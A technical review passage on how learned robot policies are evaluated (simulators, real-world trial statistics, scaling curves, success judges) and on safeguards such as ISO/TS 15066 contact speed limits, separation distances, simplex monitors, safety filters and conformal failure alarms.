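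Researchers have often checked their simulators in settings that closely match the ones the simulators were built or trained on. *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) reports strong correlations for a video model, but the starting positions came from the same distribution as the model's training data. X Square Robot measured its correlation of 0.84 in a copy of one green booth. X2Real also varies the backgrounds, lighting and objects, which lowers the best policy's simulated success rate from 53.9% to 34.3%. A drop of that kind is plausible, but no real robot has attempted those scenes, so the correlation measured in the booth doesn't show that the size of the drop is right.

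Agreement also depends on which policies the researchers tested. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) warns that a simulator tuned on familiar policies may misrank one that gets into new situations or exploits an error in the simulator. For example, a policy trained under the gripper rule in Nishizawa and colleagues' simulator might learn to lift a cup by touching it lightly with both fingers instead of squeezing it, which would work in simulation but not in reality. Nishizawa and colleagues didn't train any policies in their simulator, so their results don't have this problem.

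Nishizawa and colleagues tested whether engineers could judge a simulator by how realistic its images are, without running the robot. For each of several standard measures of image quality, they set a pass mark using two of their scenes and used it to predict whether the simulator would rank the policies correctly in the third. The best measure was right in 32 of 45 cases, while assuming that the simulator was always right would have been correct in 35.

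Checking a simulator directly against reality requires the real-world tests it was supposed to replace. *RobotArena ∞* (2025) simulates scenes from many laboratories' videos, but compares its simulator with reality on only one task, putting a carrot on a plate. A wider comparison would have required rebuilding all those scenes and running real robots in them.

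## Real-world trials in changed and unseen environments

A trial on a real robot has no sim-to-real gap, because the friction, light and contact are real. But it shows only what the robot did once in one place. Whether it supports a prediction about other places depends on how the testers chose their trials and whether the robot's program stays the same afterwards.

### What a run of successes proves

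Suppose that a fixed policy fails with probability $p$ in each trial and that the trials don't influence one another. The probability of $n$ successes in a row is then $(1-p)^n$. After $n$ trials without a failure, testers can rule out, with 95% confidence, every failure rate for which this probability is below 5%. The highest rate they can't rule out is

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

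| Trials without a failure | Highest failure rate not ruled out |
|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% |

One failure in 100 trials raises the upper limit on the failure rate from 3.0% to 4.7%. Liao, Cui and colleagues (2026) note in *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* that robotics papers usually report fewer than 15 trials per task. Even 15 successes in 15 trials are compatible with a failure rate as high as 18%.

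This bound is tighter than a PAC-Bayes bound because the testers settle on one policy before the trials begin. After 1,000 trials without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate at 99% confidence is 0.46%. In the earlier example, where engineers used the same 1,000 environments to choose the policy, it was 1.4%.

The bound holds only if later use resembles the trials. In the hospital with three glass rooms out of 100, a tester who picks a room at random 30 times has a 40% chance of never picking a glass one. The bound then limits the failure rate to 9.5%, which is correct, since the true rate is 3%. In the hospital where 40 rooms have glass walls, the same robot fails 40% of the time, which could not be predicted from the 30 successes in the first hospital.

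A hundred successful runs in the same room count as only one trial of the hospital's rooms, so repeating them doesn't lower the limit on the share of rooms where the robot fails. With $n = 1$, that limit is 95%.

### Predicting untried combinations

Testers can also choose what to change. In factor-based testing, they list features that might affect the robot, such as camera position, table height, the objects and the wording of the instruction, and vary them separately and together. There are soon too many combinations to try, so they use a statistical model to predict the results of the untried ones.

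To test how well this works, Liao and colleagues trained π0, a general-purpose policy, on three tasks: picking up a block, setting a cup upright, and taking the lid off a pot to put a block inside. They varied the object's position on an 11-by-11 grid and used three table heights and three camera positions. They began by trying every combination that their robot arm could reach, which took 2,331 trials of about a minute each. An operator scored each trial by how far the robot got, using a scale of 0 to 6 for the pot task, for example.

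The simplest of their statistical models, a Gaussian process, assumes that similar setups lead to similar scores. It measures the similarity of two setups $x$ and $x'$ by

$$k(x, x') = \sigma^2 \exp\left(-\sum_i \frac{(x_i - x'_i)^2}{\ell_i^2}\right)$$

Here $x_i$ is the value of factor $i$, and the scale $\ell_i$ comes from the trials. If $\ell_i$ is large, changing that factor hardly affects the score. The model gives every untried setup a predicted score and an uncertainty, and the testers use these to choose the next trial:

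1. Run 30 setups chosen at random.
2. Fit the model to all the scores so far.
3. Run the setup that should teach the model most, and return to step 2 until the budget of 100 trials runs out.

With setups chosen in this way, the model typically needed 20 to 40 fewer trials to match the best accuracy that random testing reached with 100. Liao and colleagues compared the two methods using real outcomes from the completed trials, without running new ones. The choice of setups may not fully explain the reduction, because random testing always used a Gaussian process, while the best active version used a group of four small neural networks, which learned faster.

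The predictions of average scores were good, including for table heights and camera positions that the policy had not trained on. The error for individual setups levelled off above zero, probably in part because operators score inconsistently and the policy is slightly random.

Liao and colleagues also found that the effects of several changes roughly add up. If that were generally true, testers could measure each factor separately and skip the combinations. But their own results include a clear exception. In part of the grid, the average scores for the pot task before any further training were:

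| Camera | Low table | High table |
|---|---|---|
| Back | 3.43 | 4.06 |
| Right | 1.00 | 3.83 |

Lowering the table by two inches reduced the policy's score by 0.63 points with the camera at the back and by 2.83 points with the camera on the right. A tester who had tried only the other three combinations of table height and camera position and added up the effects would have predicted a score of 3.20 for the low table with the right-hand camera, more than three times the actual score. The policy had trained with both table heights and both camera positions.

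The method also predicts only within the grid. The new table height lay between the two heights used in training, and the new camera position lay between the two old ones. Lighting stayed constant, so the model can't predict the effect of changing it. Adding five levels of light and five wordings of the instruction would turn the 804 setups of the block task into 20,100, or about 335 hours of trials. Choosing the trials well would save most of those hours, but the method still can't predict the effect of a factor, such as glass, that the tester hasn't thought of.

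Retraining the policy makes the predictions out of date. When Liao and colleagues added demonstrations at places where the robot had failed, its average score rose, but it did worse in a few places than before.

### Stopping when the evidence is strong enough

Engineers often only need to know whether a new policy is better than the old one. They usually fix the number of trials beforehand, because checking the results repeatedly and stopping when they are favourable makes lucky streaks look like improvements. *Beyond Binary Success* describes N-SCORE, a method that lets them check after every trial.

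The engineers run both policies once and give each a score between 0 and 1, $r_0$ for the old policy and $r_1$ for the new one. They keep a running total of the evidence, which starts at $X_0 = 1$ and changes after each pair of runs:

$$X_{n+1} = X_n \big(1 + \xi\,(r_1 - r_0)\big)$$

The number $\xi$, between 0 and 1, determines how much each result changes $X$, and the method sets it from the earlier results. The engineers declare the new policy better when $X$ reaches 20. With $\xi$ at 0.5, a success for the new policy against a failure for the old one multiplies $X$ by 1.5, so eight such results in a row are enough to reach 20. If the new policy is no better, $X$ doesn't grow on average, and the probability that it ever reaches 20 is at most one in 20, however often the engineers check it.

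The paper's theorem misstates this guarantee as a 5% limit on the probability that a declared winner is no better. The proof instead shows that a policy that is no better has at most a 5% chance of being declared a winner. Suppose a company tests 100 new policies, ten of which are better, and the method finds all ten. It may also declare four or five of the other 90 better, so nearly a third of its declared winners could be false.

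The largest savings came from simulated trials, where N-SCORE needed 598 runs instead of 2,000. On real robots, it compared two policies on five household and workshop tasks in 286 runs instead of the usual fixed 500. The best sequential method that counts only success and failure needed 376. Partial credit explains most of this difference, because it distinguishes a robot that nearly finishes from one that never moves. An older method that also accepts partial credit needed only 260 runs. N-SCORE did better in a larger comparison of four policies, where it needed 1,419 real trials and the older method needed 1,881.

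However, partial credit measures average progress through a task rather than how often the robot finishes it. A policy that always stops 80% of the way through a task scores higher than one that finishes 70% of the time and otherwise does nothing, though most people would want the second robot.

Like the zero-failure bound, the guarantee requires independent trials from a single distribution. If researchers test both policies only in a laboratory, they learn only which policy is better in that laboratory.

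### How success grows with the number of training rooms

None of these methods predicts how a robot will perform in a kind of room where it hasn't been tested. A different approach is to train versions of the robot in increasing numbers of rooms, test each version in new rooms, and look for a pattern in the results.

*Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2024) is the most thorough attempt at this with a real arm. People carried hand-held grippers into 32 places and recorded themselves doing two tasks: pretending to pour from a capped bottle into a mug, and placing a computer mouse on a mouse pad. The researchers trained policies on data from 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 of the places, each with its own object, and tested every policy in eight new places with new objects. The tester didn't know which policy was running.

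More places helped far more than more recordings in each place. With 32 places, the results stopped improving at about 1,600 recordings, or 50 per place. The paper reports that the shortfall from a perfect score falls roughly as a power law in the number of places $M$. For the mouse task, the published scores $S$ give

$$1 - S \approx 1.26\, M^{-0.68}$$

Each doubling of the number of places therefore cuts the shortfall by about 38%. The paper uses this formula to predict that a score of 0.99 would require 1,191 places, but does not test this prediction.

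| Training places | Measured score | Score from the formula |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.13 | −0.26 |
| 2 | 0.15 | 0.21 |
| 4 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| 8 | 0.56 | 0.69 |
| 16 | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| 32 | 0.92 | 0.88 |

The power law fits the data only roughly. It gives an impossible negative score for one place, overestimates the scores in the middle and underestimates them at the end. A power law fitted to only the last three points would reach 0.99 at about 175 places instead of 1,191. Six points are too few to show which forecast is better, or whether the score would level off before reaching 0.99.

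*π0.5* (2025) reports a similar experiment with wheeled, two-armed robots that tidy kitchens and bedrooms. Physical Intelligence trained versions of its policy on data from 3 to 104 locations, with the same number of training samples for each, and tested them in mock homes that were new to the robot. Performance on four tasks, such as making a bed and putting dishes in the sink, generally rose with the number of locations. The version trained on 104 locations did about as well as one trained on data from the test homes. This suggests that unfamiliar surroundings were no longer the main cause of failure, so training on more homes might not help much with these tasks.

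The company also ran the complete policy in three real homes, with ten trials per task, and found that the mock homes had been fairly representative. But with only three homes, even a perfect record would mean, by the zero-failure bound, that the robot could still fail in up to 63% of homes.

More recent results show that the curve can flatten early. *RoboCasa365* (2026) trained policies in simulated kitchens and tested them in ten new ones. The success rate was 29.6% after training in five kitchens, 39.6% after 25 and 44.7% after 2,500. If the failure rate had followed a power law through the first two results, the success rate would have reached about 61% with 2,500 kitchens. In *MolmoB0T* (2026), which also used simulated training data, adding training environments had little effect when the number of demonstrations was fixed at 50,000. The researchers suggest that variety in shapes and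 movements matters more than variety in backgrounds. Another reason may be that each environment already contained several rooms.

*GE-Act 2.0* (2026) studies the amount of data instead, using up to 30,000 hours of it and 100 real tasks ranging from pushing a box to folding. Its curves relate success to hours of training, not to the number of different rooms a robot needs, so ten thousand hours in one warehouse would count the same as ten thousand hours spread over a thousand homes.

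### A curve with no room in it

The formula for the mouse task takes only the number of training places as input. Unlike a predictive theory $T(r, \pi, e)$, it has no term for the new room, so it predicts the same score for a room with plaster walls and one made of glass.

A robot's average success rate across new environments can be much higher than its rate in one of them. *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* claims that 32 training places are enough for a success rate of about 90% in "any new environment". Averaged over the eight test places, the success rates for the four tasks were between 85% and 92.5%. But in the pouring task, the robot succeeded in all five trials at four of the places and in only two of five at another.

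That bad result might be partly bad luck. Even if the robot had the same 85% chance of success everywhere, there would be about a 19% chance of it doing that badly in at least one of eight places. Five trials per place are too few to distinguish a difficult room from bad luck, and the curve can't distinguish them either, because it is fitted to averages. A buyer therefore couldn't use either to find out in advance whether the robot would struggle in their own room.

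Each curve also applies to only one combination of robot, network and training method, so a company that changes its network has to measure a new curve. With the same recordings of the pouring task, the largest vision network scored 0.90 and the smallest 0.66. The largest scored only 0.03 when it had not first been trained on ordinary images. Physical Intelligence likewise found that its policy did significantly worse without the additional data from other robots and the web, even when it had been trained in the test homes.

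These curves are still useful for planning. An engineer can learn from them, for example, that visiting 16 more homes is a better use of a week than making 500 more recordings in the same kitchen. But they predict only average performance across homes, not how a robot will perform in a particular one.

### Whether data can replace models

The success of these policies has divided roboticists over whether they still need explicit models of objects, people and physics. Those who favour data argue that nobody can write down everything that varies in a real room, so robots should learn from recordings of that variation. *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* argues on these grounds against changing one factor at a time, because light, clutter, shapes and colours all vary at once and the robot has to cope with the combination. Physical Intelligence's tidying robot takes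 the data-driven approach quite far. Its network directly commands the arms and wheels, with no separate program to plan a path or detect collisions.

Leslie Kaelbling and Tomás Lozano-Pérez of MIT take the other side, and their objection to relying on the latest camera image applies to the pouring policy. The policy takes in only three images at a time, so it couldn't remember a drawer it looked into a minute ago. More recordings wouldn't change this, because the policy's design causes the limitation. No number of demonstrations would guarantee safety either, which is another of Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez's criteria.

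Data also becomes very expensive when a task leaves little margin for error. *The Curse of Precision* (2026) studied inserting a peg, stacking blocks and rolling a ball. The failure rate fell as a power law in the number of demonstrations $N$, which supports the case for data. But the number needed for a given success rate followed

$$\log N = a + \frac{b}{P - c}$$

where $P$ describes the precision that the task requires and $a$, $b$ and $c$ are constants fitted to the results. As $P$ approaches $c$, the amount of data grows without limit. If the last term already multiplies the data by 100, halving the distance between $P$ and $c$ raises that factor to 10,000, so the robot needs 100 times as many demonstrations as before. An engineer facing such a task would do better to add a force sensor or a guide for the peg.

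The two camps differ less in practice than in their arguments. To train the tidying policy, people labelled the steps of each task by hand, such as "pick up pillow", and the policy did significantly worse without these labels. The training data therefore included a good deal of human knowledge about how to tidy a bedroom.

The evidence clearly favours learning from data as the way to get a robot to work in most homes, and it seems unlikely that anyone could write a program by hand that tidies an unfamiliar bedroom. Data has been much less useful for predicting what the robot will do in a particular home. A fair test of such predictions would be to publish a forecast for each of 50 new homes before the robot enters them, but none of these studies did this.

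### From one city to the next

Driverless taxis offer a natural version of that test, because a company can run much the same software in several cities and measure the crashes per mile in each. If the crash rate in one city predicted the rate in the next, regulators could rely on the first city's trials.

Crash rates in two cities are hard to compare because injury crashes are rare. If a fleet has 20 injury crashes in 20 million miles in its first city, then at the same rate we would expect about two in its first 2 million miles in the second. Chance alone would often produce anything from zero to four, and even five would not be strong evidence that the second city is more dangerous for the fleet. Driving enough miles to find out may take years, and by then the company will have updated the software many times.

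A difference in crash rates between the cities could also come from the streets. Human drivers crash more often in some cities than in others, so it makes more sense to compare the taxis with human drivers on the same roads. Even if the taxis crash half as often as people in both cities, this means only that their record relative to human drivers carried over once. A third city with snow would be a new kind of environment, as glass walls are for the delivery robot, and a record from two dry cities would not show how the taxis brake on ice.

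### Who decides that a trial succeeded

Every number in these studies depends on somebody or something judging whether the robot succeeded. In Wan, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *No Free Checker*, a survey of about 150 such judges, the term is "verifier", although most of them score a run instead of proving that it meets a written specification. There are four kinds:

- people, who watch the robot or a recording and score it or compare two runs;
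- written rules, such as "the cup is within 2 cm of the plate at the end";
- neural networks trained to recognise success or progress;
- signals from the robot's own policy or its internal model of the world, such as how uncertain the policy is.

Wan and colleagues find that methods of judging a robot's success are less credible when they take less time and money. People are slow and expensive, but their judgements are closest to what the task is meant to achieve. A rule is easy to apply in simulation, where a cup's exact position is available, but a real robot has to estimate that position from images. Neural networks can score thousands of runs overnight, though some leading ones have scored a failed attempt to open a drawer as a success. The policy's own confidence score takes almost no extra computation, but it can be high even when the policy has made a mistake and failed to detect it.

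Researchers usually check automated judgements of robot trials against human judgements, but rarely report how often the human judgements are wrong. An error rate measured on one kind of recording also may not apply to another. For example, one neural network was eight percentage points less accurate on videos from a world model than on real recordings of the same tasks.

Missed failures weaken the zero-failure bound directly. If a judge overlooks a share $m$ of the failures, the limit after $n$ apparent successes rises to about

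$$\frac{3}{n(1-m)}$$

If the judge misses half the failures, 1,000 apparent successes put an upper bound of 0.6% on the failure rate, instead of 0.3%. Without a measurement of $m$, the fraction of failures the judge misses, the trials can't establish an upper bound.

Checking how closely a policy's commands match those of a person in recorded situations is no substitute for trials, because it can lead to choosing the wrong policy. In the pouring experiments, one training method produced a smaller average error than another, 0.0049 compared with 0.006, but scored only 0.72 on the real robot, while the other scored 0.90.

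Even a careful judge can use a definition of success that leaves out what matters to people nearby. In *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, the robot could knock against the power strip while unplugging a charger and still succeed. It could also push the bottle a long way across the table before picking it up, and the bottle was always capped, so nothing could spill. These rules are reasonable for measuring skill, but a high score under them is weak evidence that the robot is safe to stand next to. Wan and colleagues report that benchmarks which score safety separately from success agree that policies that complete more tasks are not safer.

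## Safeguards that do not depend on predicting the robot

Nobody can reliably forecast what a learned policy will do in a particular home, but engineers can still protect the people there by limiting how much harm the robot is able to do. They aim for a claim of this form:

$$\text{for every policy } \pi \text{ and every } e \in \mathcal{E},\quad H(r, \pi, e) \le H_{\max}$$

Here $H$ is the worst harm that robot $r$ can do in environment $e$. An arm whose motors are too weak to break a finger won't break one by squeezing it, whatever its neural network has learned. But the claim covers only a class of environments. To establish it, engineers need to know how heavy the robot is, how well it brakes and who might be standing nearby.

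### How fast an arm may touch someone

Factories traditionally used fences to keep people away from working robot arms. Collaborative arms work without a fence, so one will eventually bump into somebody. ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2016), sets limits on the force of such contacts.

An arm can hardly control its force during a collision that lasts a fraction of a second, so engineers convert the force limit into a speed limit. *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli, 2026) derives the speed limit from a simple model in which the arm is a mass $m_R$ moving at speed $v$, the body part it hits is a mass $m_H$ at rest, and the soft tissue between them is a spring of stiffness $k$.

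1. The spring is shortest when the arm and the body part are moving at the same speed. Because momentum stays constant, this speed is $v_* = m_R v/(m_R + m_H)$.
2. By then, the two masses together have lost this much kinetic energy:

$$\frac{1}{2} m_R v^2 - \frac{1}{2}(m_R + m_H)v_*^2 = \frac{1}{2}\mu v^2, \qquad \mu = \frac{m_R\, m_H}{m_R + m_H}$$

3. The spring has stored this energy. A spring that pushes back with force $F$ holds $F^2/2k$.
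4. Setting the two amounts equal gives the highest speed at which the force stays within $F$:

$$v = \frac{F}{\sqrt{\mu k}}$$

The quantity $\mu$ is the reduced mass. Whether the arm bounces off afterwards makes no difference, because the force has already peaked.

For the chest, DGUV's *Collaborative robot systems* (2017), a guide from the German accident insurers, lists a limit of 140 newtons, doubled to 280 for a brief impact, and a stiffness of 25,000 newtons per metre. Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi (2023), in *Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066*, give the mass as 40 kg. For the arm, the specification counts half the mass of the moving parts plus the load, so an arm with 16 kg of moving parts and a 2 kg load counts as 10 kg. The reduced mass is then 8 kg, and the speed limit is

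$$v = \frac{280}{\sqrt{8 \times 25{,}000}} \approx 0.63 \text{ metres per second}$$

ISO wrote in 2016 that it expected the values to evolve. According to Zanella and colleagues, the 2025 revision of ISO 10218-2, the standard for industrial robot installations, includes them unchanged in Annex M.

Contact within the limits can still hurt. The limits cover both force and pressure, and the pressure limits come from a study in which researchers pressed on the bodies of 100 volunteers until it began to hurt. DGUV explains that each pressure limit is the third quartile of the results, so about three quarters of the volunteers felt pain at a lower pressure. The volunteers were healthy adults, which is a reason for caution about using the same limits for hospital patients or small children.

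### What the speed limit leaves out

The formula gives very different speeds for different parts of the body. For the same 10 kg arm, they are as follows, in metres per second:

| Body part | Free to recoil | Clamped, ISO's method | Clamped, unable to move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest | 0.63 | 0.31 | 0.28 |
| Lower arm | 1.24 | 0.62 | 0.25 |
| Hand | 1.36 | 0.68 | 0.16 |
| Face | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.08 |

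When an arm can trap a hand against a table, ISO/TS 15066 halves the permitted force but still treats the hand as a 0.6 kg mass that can recoil. Zanella and colleagues object that a trapped hand can't recoil, so they treat it as infinitely heavy. The reduced mass then equals the robot's mass, and the speed limit for the hand falls from 0.68 to 0.16 metres per second. The objection seems right, and it matters in practice because DGUV finds that clamped hands and lower arms determine the design of most installations.

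A motor that keeps pushing after the impact adds force that the formula doesn't include, so the arm needs a separate force limit. *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces* (2022) uses a limit of 280 newtons for the first half second and 140 newtons after that, which gives the arm half a second to stop pushing.

Sharp edges concentrate the force on a small area. The pressure limit for the breastbone is 120 newtons per square centimetre, or 240 in a brief impact. A blade that hits the breastbone over an area of one square millimetre may therefore exert no more than 2.4 newtons. Even if the formula applied to blades, it would limit the 10 kg arm to about 5 millimetres per second. In Control Design's *Robots allowed contact with humans under new collaborative specification*, Roberta Nelson Shea of Universal Robots, which makes collaborative arms, asks whether a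 weak robot that handles a knife is acceptable. By this calculation, it is acceptable only if something keeps people away from the knife.

Padding lets a robot move faster by enlarging the contact area, but a separate limit on force restricts the gain. On the breastbone, a contact area of one square centimetre permits 240 newtons and a speed of 0.54 metres per second. With two square centimetres, the pressure limit would permit 480 newtons, but the force limit is 280, so the speed rises only to 0.63 metres per second. Zanella and colleagues write that this doubling of the area lets the robot move twice as fast, but they ignore the force limit.

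The formula also does not account for what the robot is carrying. A robot moving at 0.3 metres per second can tip hot soup over someone while staying within every limit on force. ISO (2025) excludes dangerous loads such as molten metal from the scope of ISO 10218-2, along with the hazards of an arm that travels on a mobile platform. A push well below the pain threshold can still make a frail person fall. DGUV requires that the robot never knock the operator over, but whether a push does so depends on the person's balance and the floor, which the formula leaves out.

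Finally, $v$ is the speed of the arm relative to the person, so someone who walks into a stationary arm at 1.5 metres per second exceeds the chest limit.

If there is no information about what a robot arm might hit, its speed limit must cover the worst case. For one research arm, Zanella and colleagues calculated an average limit of 1.77 metres per second for contact with a person's back, provided that nothing could trap the person. Without information about the body part or the risk of clamping, the limit was about 0.10 metres per second. To move faster, the robot would have to recognise people and their surroundings correctly, so the safeguard would depend on perception, which is much harder to verify than a speed limit.

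Engineers can test the finished installation without a theory of the policy. DGUV recommends driving the arm into a fixed measuring device with a spring that imitates a human body part. It also recommends repeating the inspection about once a year, since worn brakes or a new tool can change the result. However, the test covers only the collisions that somebody anticipated.

### Keeping a distance

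If contact would be dangerous at any useful speed, the robot has to stop before a person reaches it. ISO defines the protective separation distance as the shortest permissible distance between a person and any moving, hazardous part of the robot. In simplified form, it is

$$S = v_H\,(T_r + T_s) + v_R\, T_r + B + Z$$

The first term is how far the person can travel, at speed $v_H$, while the robot reacts for a time $T_r$ and brakes for a time $T_s$. The second is how far the robot travels, at speed $v_R$, before it starts to brake. $B$ is the robot's braking distance, and $Z$ allows for errors in the measured positions. The proof by Mitsch and colleagues for moving obstacles uses much the same quantities.

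Suppose a person walks at 1.6 metres per second towards a robot that moves at 1 metre per second, reacts in 0.1 seconds and then takes 0.4 seconds to brake to a stop. In those 0.5 seconds, the person covers 0.8 metres, and the robot covers 0.1 metres before braking and 0.2 while braking. With 0.1 metres added for sensor error, the required separation is 1.2 metres. At half the speed and with the same brakes, the robot needs only 0.68 metres, so many installations slow the robot in stages as someone approaches.

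The calculation works for any policy, but it starts only when a sensor has detected the person. Somebody who steps out from behind a pillar may be only 0.6 metres away when the robot first detects them. That distance is sufficient only if the robot is already moving at about 0.41 metres per second or less, so it has to slow down at every corner, whether or not anyone is there. A laser scanner that scans only at knee height may also miss a patient lying on the floor. If the sensor misses a person, no allowance for error in $Z$ will help, because the robot doesn't calculate a distance to someone it hasn't detected.

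### A simple backup for a complex policy

A runtime monitor can enforce speed and distance limits. It is a separate component that checks the robot while it runs and can slow, stop or override it. One well-known design is the simplex arrangement, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s so that engineers could test new control software in a running system without endangering it. It has a complex, unverified policy, a simple, verified backup controller, and a rule for switching between them.

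Let $\mathcal{R}$ be the set of recoverable states, from which the backup can keep the robot safe whatever the surroundings do within the assumed range $W$. In each cycle, the monitor proceeds as follows:

1. Take the action $a$ that the complex policy proposes.
2. Work out every state $s'$ that could result by the next cycle, for any disturbance in $W$.
3. If all these states are in $\mathcal{R}$, carry out the action.
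4. Otherwise, let the backup choose the action.

If the robot starts in $\mathcal{R}$, it never leaves, because every action the monitor permits leads to another recoverable state and, by the definition of $\mathcal{R}$, so does every action of the backup. This holds however the policy works, even if it is a network with billions of parameters. The undecidability theorems don't rule out this guarantee, since the monitor checks only one action at a time.

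For a delivery robot, the backup could be a program that only brakes. The recoverable states are then those from which the robot can stop before reaching the nearest obstacle, and the switching rule is the clearance condition that Mitsch and colleagues proved.

On a wet floor, this monitor would switch too late, just as the robot in the earlier example braked too late. If the policy and the monitor rely on the same lidar, neither detects a glass pane, so the monitor doesn't switch to the verified backup. Engineers can reduce this risk by giving the monitor a sensor that fails in different circumstances, such as an ultrasonic one.

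A robot can also get stuck if its policy keeps proposing the same forbidden action. Suppose a delivery robot drives towards a box and the backup stops it. The box is still there, so the policy proposes driving forward again and the backup stops it again. The robot stays safe but never completes its delivery.

### Changing the action as little as possible

A safety filter interferes less than a full switch to the backup. It replaces the policy's action with the nearest one that satisfies the safety rules:

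$$a_{\text{safe}} = \arg\min_{a'} \lVert a' - a \rVert^2 \quad \text{such that } a' \text{ satisfies the rules}$$

The rule often comes from a barrier function, which must never become negative. For a slow robot that can change its velocity almost instantly, the distance $D$ to a wall can serve as the barrier function. The filter lets it shrink only at a rate proportional to what is left:

$$\frac{dD}{dt} \ge -\gamma D$$

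With $\gamma$ at 1 per second, the robot may approach the wall at up to 0.3 metres per second when it is 0.3 metres away. Suppose the policy commands 0.8 metres per second towards the wall and 0.6 along it. The filter reduces the speed towards the wall to 0.3 and leaves the speed along it unchanged, so the robot keeps moving along the wall instead of stopping. According to Zanella and colleagues, engineers in physical-contact research mainly use such filters to enforce the contact-speed limit.

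Sometimes no permitted action exists. For example, a robot can't keep its distance from both a wall in front of it and a person hurrying towards it from behind. Engineers have to decide in advance which rule gives way, or choose rules that keep the robot out of such places by requiring it to have an escape route at all times. If the robot uses a learned policy, the filter can also push it into positions that never occurred in the policy's training data. The policy may then do something even less sensible, which the filter must also correct.

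A filter can also limit how much energy the controller feeds into the arm. The software tracks the remaining allowance, known as a virtual energy tank, and blocks any command that would add energy once the tank is empty. The 10 kg arm has a kinetic energy of about 2 joules at its chest limit of 0.63 metres per second, so a tank that starts with less would keep the arm from reaching that speed from rest, unless something else speeds it up. Zanella and colleagues report that one group trained a reinforcement-learning policy to do its task within such a limit.

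The right amount of energy for the tank is difficult to choose. With too little, the arm may stop halfway through a task, and with too much, the tank never empties and so provides no protection. Limiting the total energy doesn't limit how fast the controller releases it, so some designs also limit power.

All these filters enforce rules that people have written in terms of measurable quantities, so a filter whose rules cover only walls and speeds won't stop a robot from putting a metal bowl in the microwave.

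### Alarms with a limited rate of false alarms

For failures that nobody can express as a rule, engineers can train a second network to watch the policy and give a failure score at every moment. They then have to decide how high the score must be to trigger an alarm. Conformal prediction is a way of setting this threshold from recorded runs, without assuming anything about how the scores behave:

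1. Record $n$ successful runs that nobody used to train the detector.
2. Write down the highest failure score in each run.
3. Sort these numbers and use the one in position $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$ as the threshold.

The probability that a new successful run triggers an alarm is then at most $\alpha$. With 99 recorded runs and $\alpha$ at 5%, the threshold is the 95th lowest score. If the new run is of the same kind as the recorded ones, its highest score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, and only the top five places trigger an alarm. A 5% limit requires at least 19 recorded runs.

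This assumes exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the recorded runs and the new one is equally likely. Independent runs from a single environment distribution satisfy this assumption. Runs in one building followed by a run in another generally don't, and a change in lighting that raises every score could set off the alarm repeatedly.

The guarantee also covers only false alarms, so a detector that never raised an alarm would satisfy it. To limit the share of missed failures to 5% in the same way, engineers would need recordings of at least 19 failures, and a robot that rarely fails provides few. The failures that occur in use would also have to resemble the recorded ones.

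*FailureSpot* (2026) tests alarms of this kind on three vision-language-action policies, including π0, with a set of ten long manipulation tasks. Following *SAFE* (2025), an earlier detector, it lets the threshold vary over the course of a run, because some stages of a task produce high scores even when nothing is wrong. It sets the threshold from successful runs on tasks the detector has seen and measures performance on unseen tasks. This is a useful test, but the conformal guarantee doesn't extend to the unseen tasks, because their runs don't come from the same distribution as those used to set the threshold.

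The main accuracy measure in *FailureSpot* is balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failing moments that the detector flags and the share of normal moments that it does not flag. A detector with rates of 80% and 95% has a balanced accuracy of 87.5%, and so does one with those rates reversed. The second detector misses a quarter as many failing moments as the first but flags four times as many normal ones, so an engineer needs to see both rates. Rates per moment also don't show how many runs contain false alarms. If a detector wrongly flags 1% of normal moments in runs of 300 moments each, it could raise a false alarm in every run or in only one run out of 100.

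If a robot seldom fails, most of the alerts from even a good alarm can be false. For example, a robot might fail in 20 of 1,000 runs and have an alarm that detects 80% of the failures but also goes off in 5% of the successful runs. The alarm would catch 16 failures, miss four and interrupt 49 successful runs. About three quarters of its alerts would be false, and the staff might well start to ignore them.

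The alarm must also come early enough for someone to intervene. *FailureSpot* compares the average alarm time in failed runs with the average time at which the failures began. Strict thresholds reduce false alarms but tend to delay real ones. Even if the two averages are close, some alarms could have come much too early and others too late to intervene.

### When cutting the power is dangerous

Most of these safeguards work by stopping the robot. Stopping is usually harmless for an arm bolted to a table or a wheeled robot on a level floor, and an emergency button can cut power to the motors while the brakes engage. But cutting the power makes a two-legged robot fall, because it needs its motors to constantly correct its balance.

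A rough calculation shows how serious this is. Suppose that a robot 1.7 metres tall with a mass of 60 kg topples like a rigid pole of length $L$ whose foot doesn't slip. All the energy of its height turns into rotation, so its head reaches the ground at

$$v = \sqrt{3gL} \approx 7.1 \text{ metres per second}$$

This is 11 times the chest limit for the 10 kg arm, and the fall releases about 500 joules, compared with 2 joules for the arm. A real robot would probably fold at the knees and land less hard, but even a small fraction of this energy is far beyond the contact limits. Cutting the power is therefore safe only if people stay further away by at least the robot's height. In the earlier example, the separation distance would grow from 1.2 to 2.9 metres, which rules out most work that people and robots might do together.

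A legged robot could kneel or sit down before it switches off. But this requires working motors, a charged battery and working balance software, and a fault in one of these may be the reason for the emergency stop. Brakes that lock the joints when the power fails can keep a four-legged robot standing if its centre of mass is above the area between its feet. They are much less useful for a two-legged robot in the middle of a step.

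This undermines the simplex arrangement, because its backup has to be simple enough to verify. A wheeled robot's backup only has to brake, but a walking robot's has to lower a heavy body to the ground under control, possibly on a slippery floor, on stairs or next to a toddler. Whether that succeeds depends on the environment, so engineers still have to predict the robot's behaviour, which the backup was meant to make unnecessary.

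### Robots that check their own assumptions

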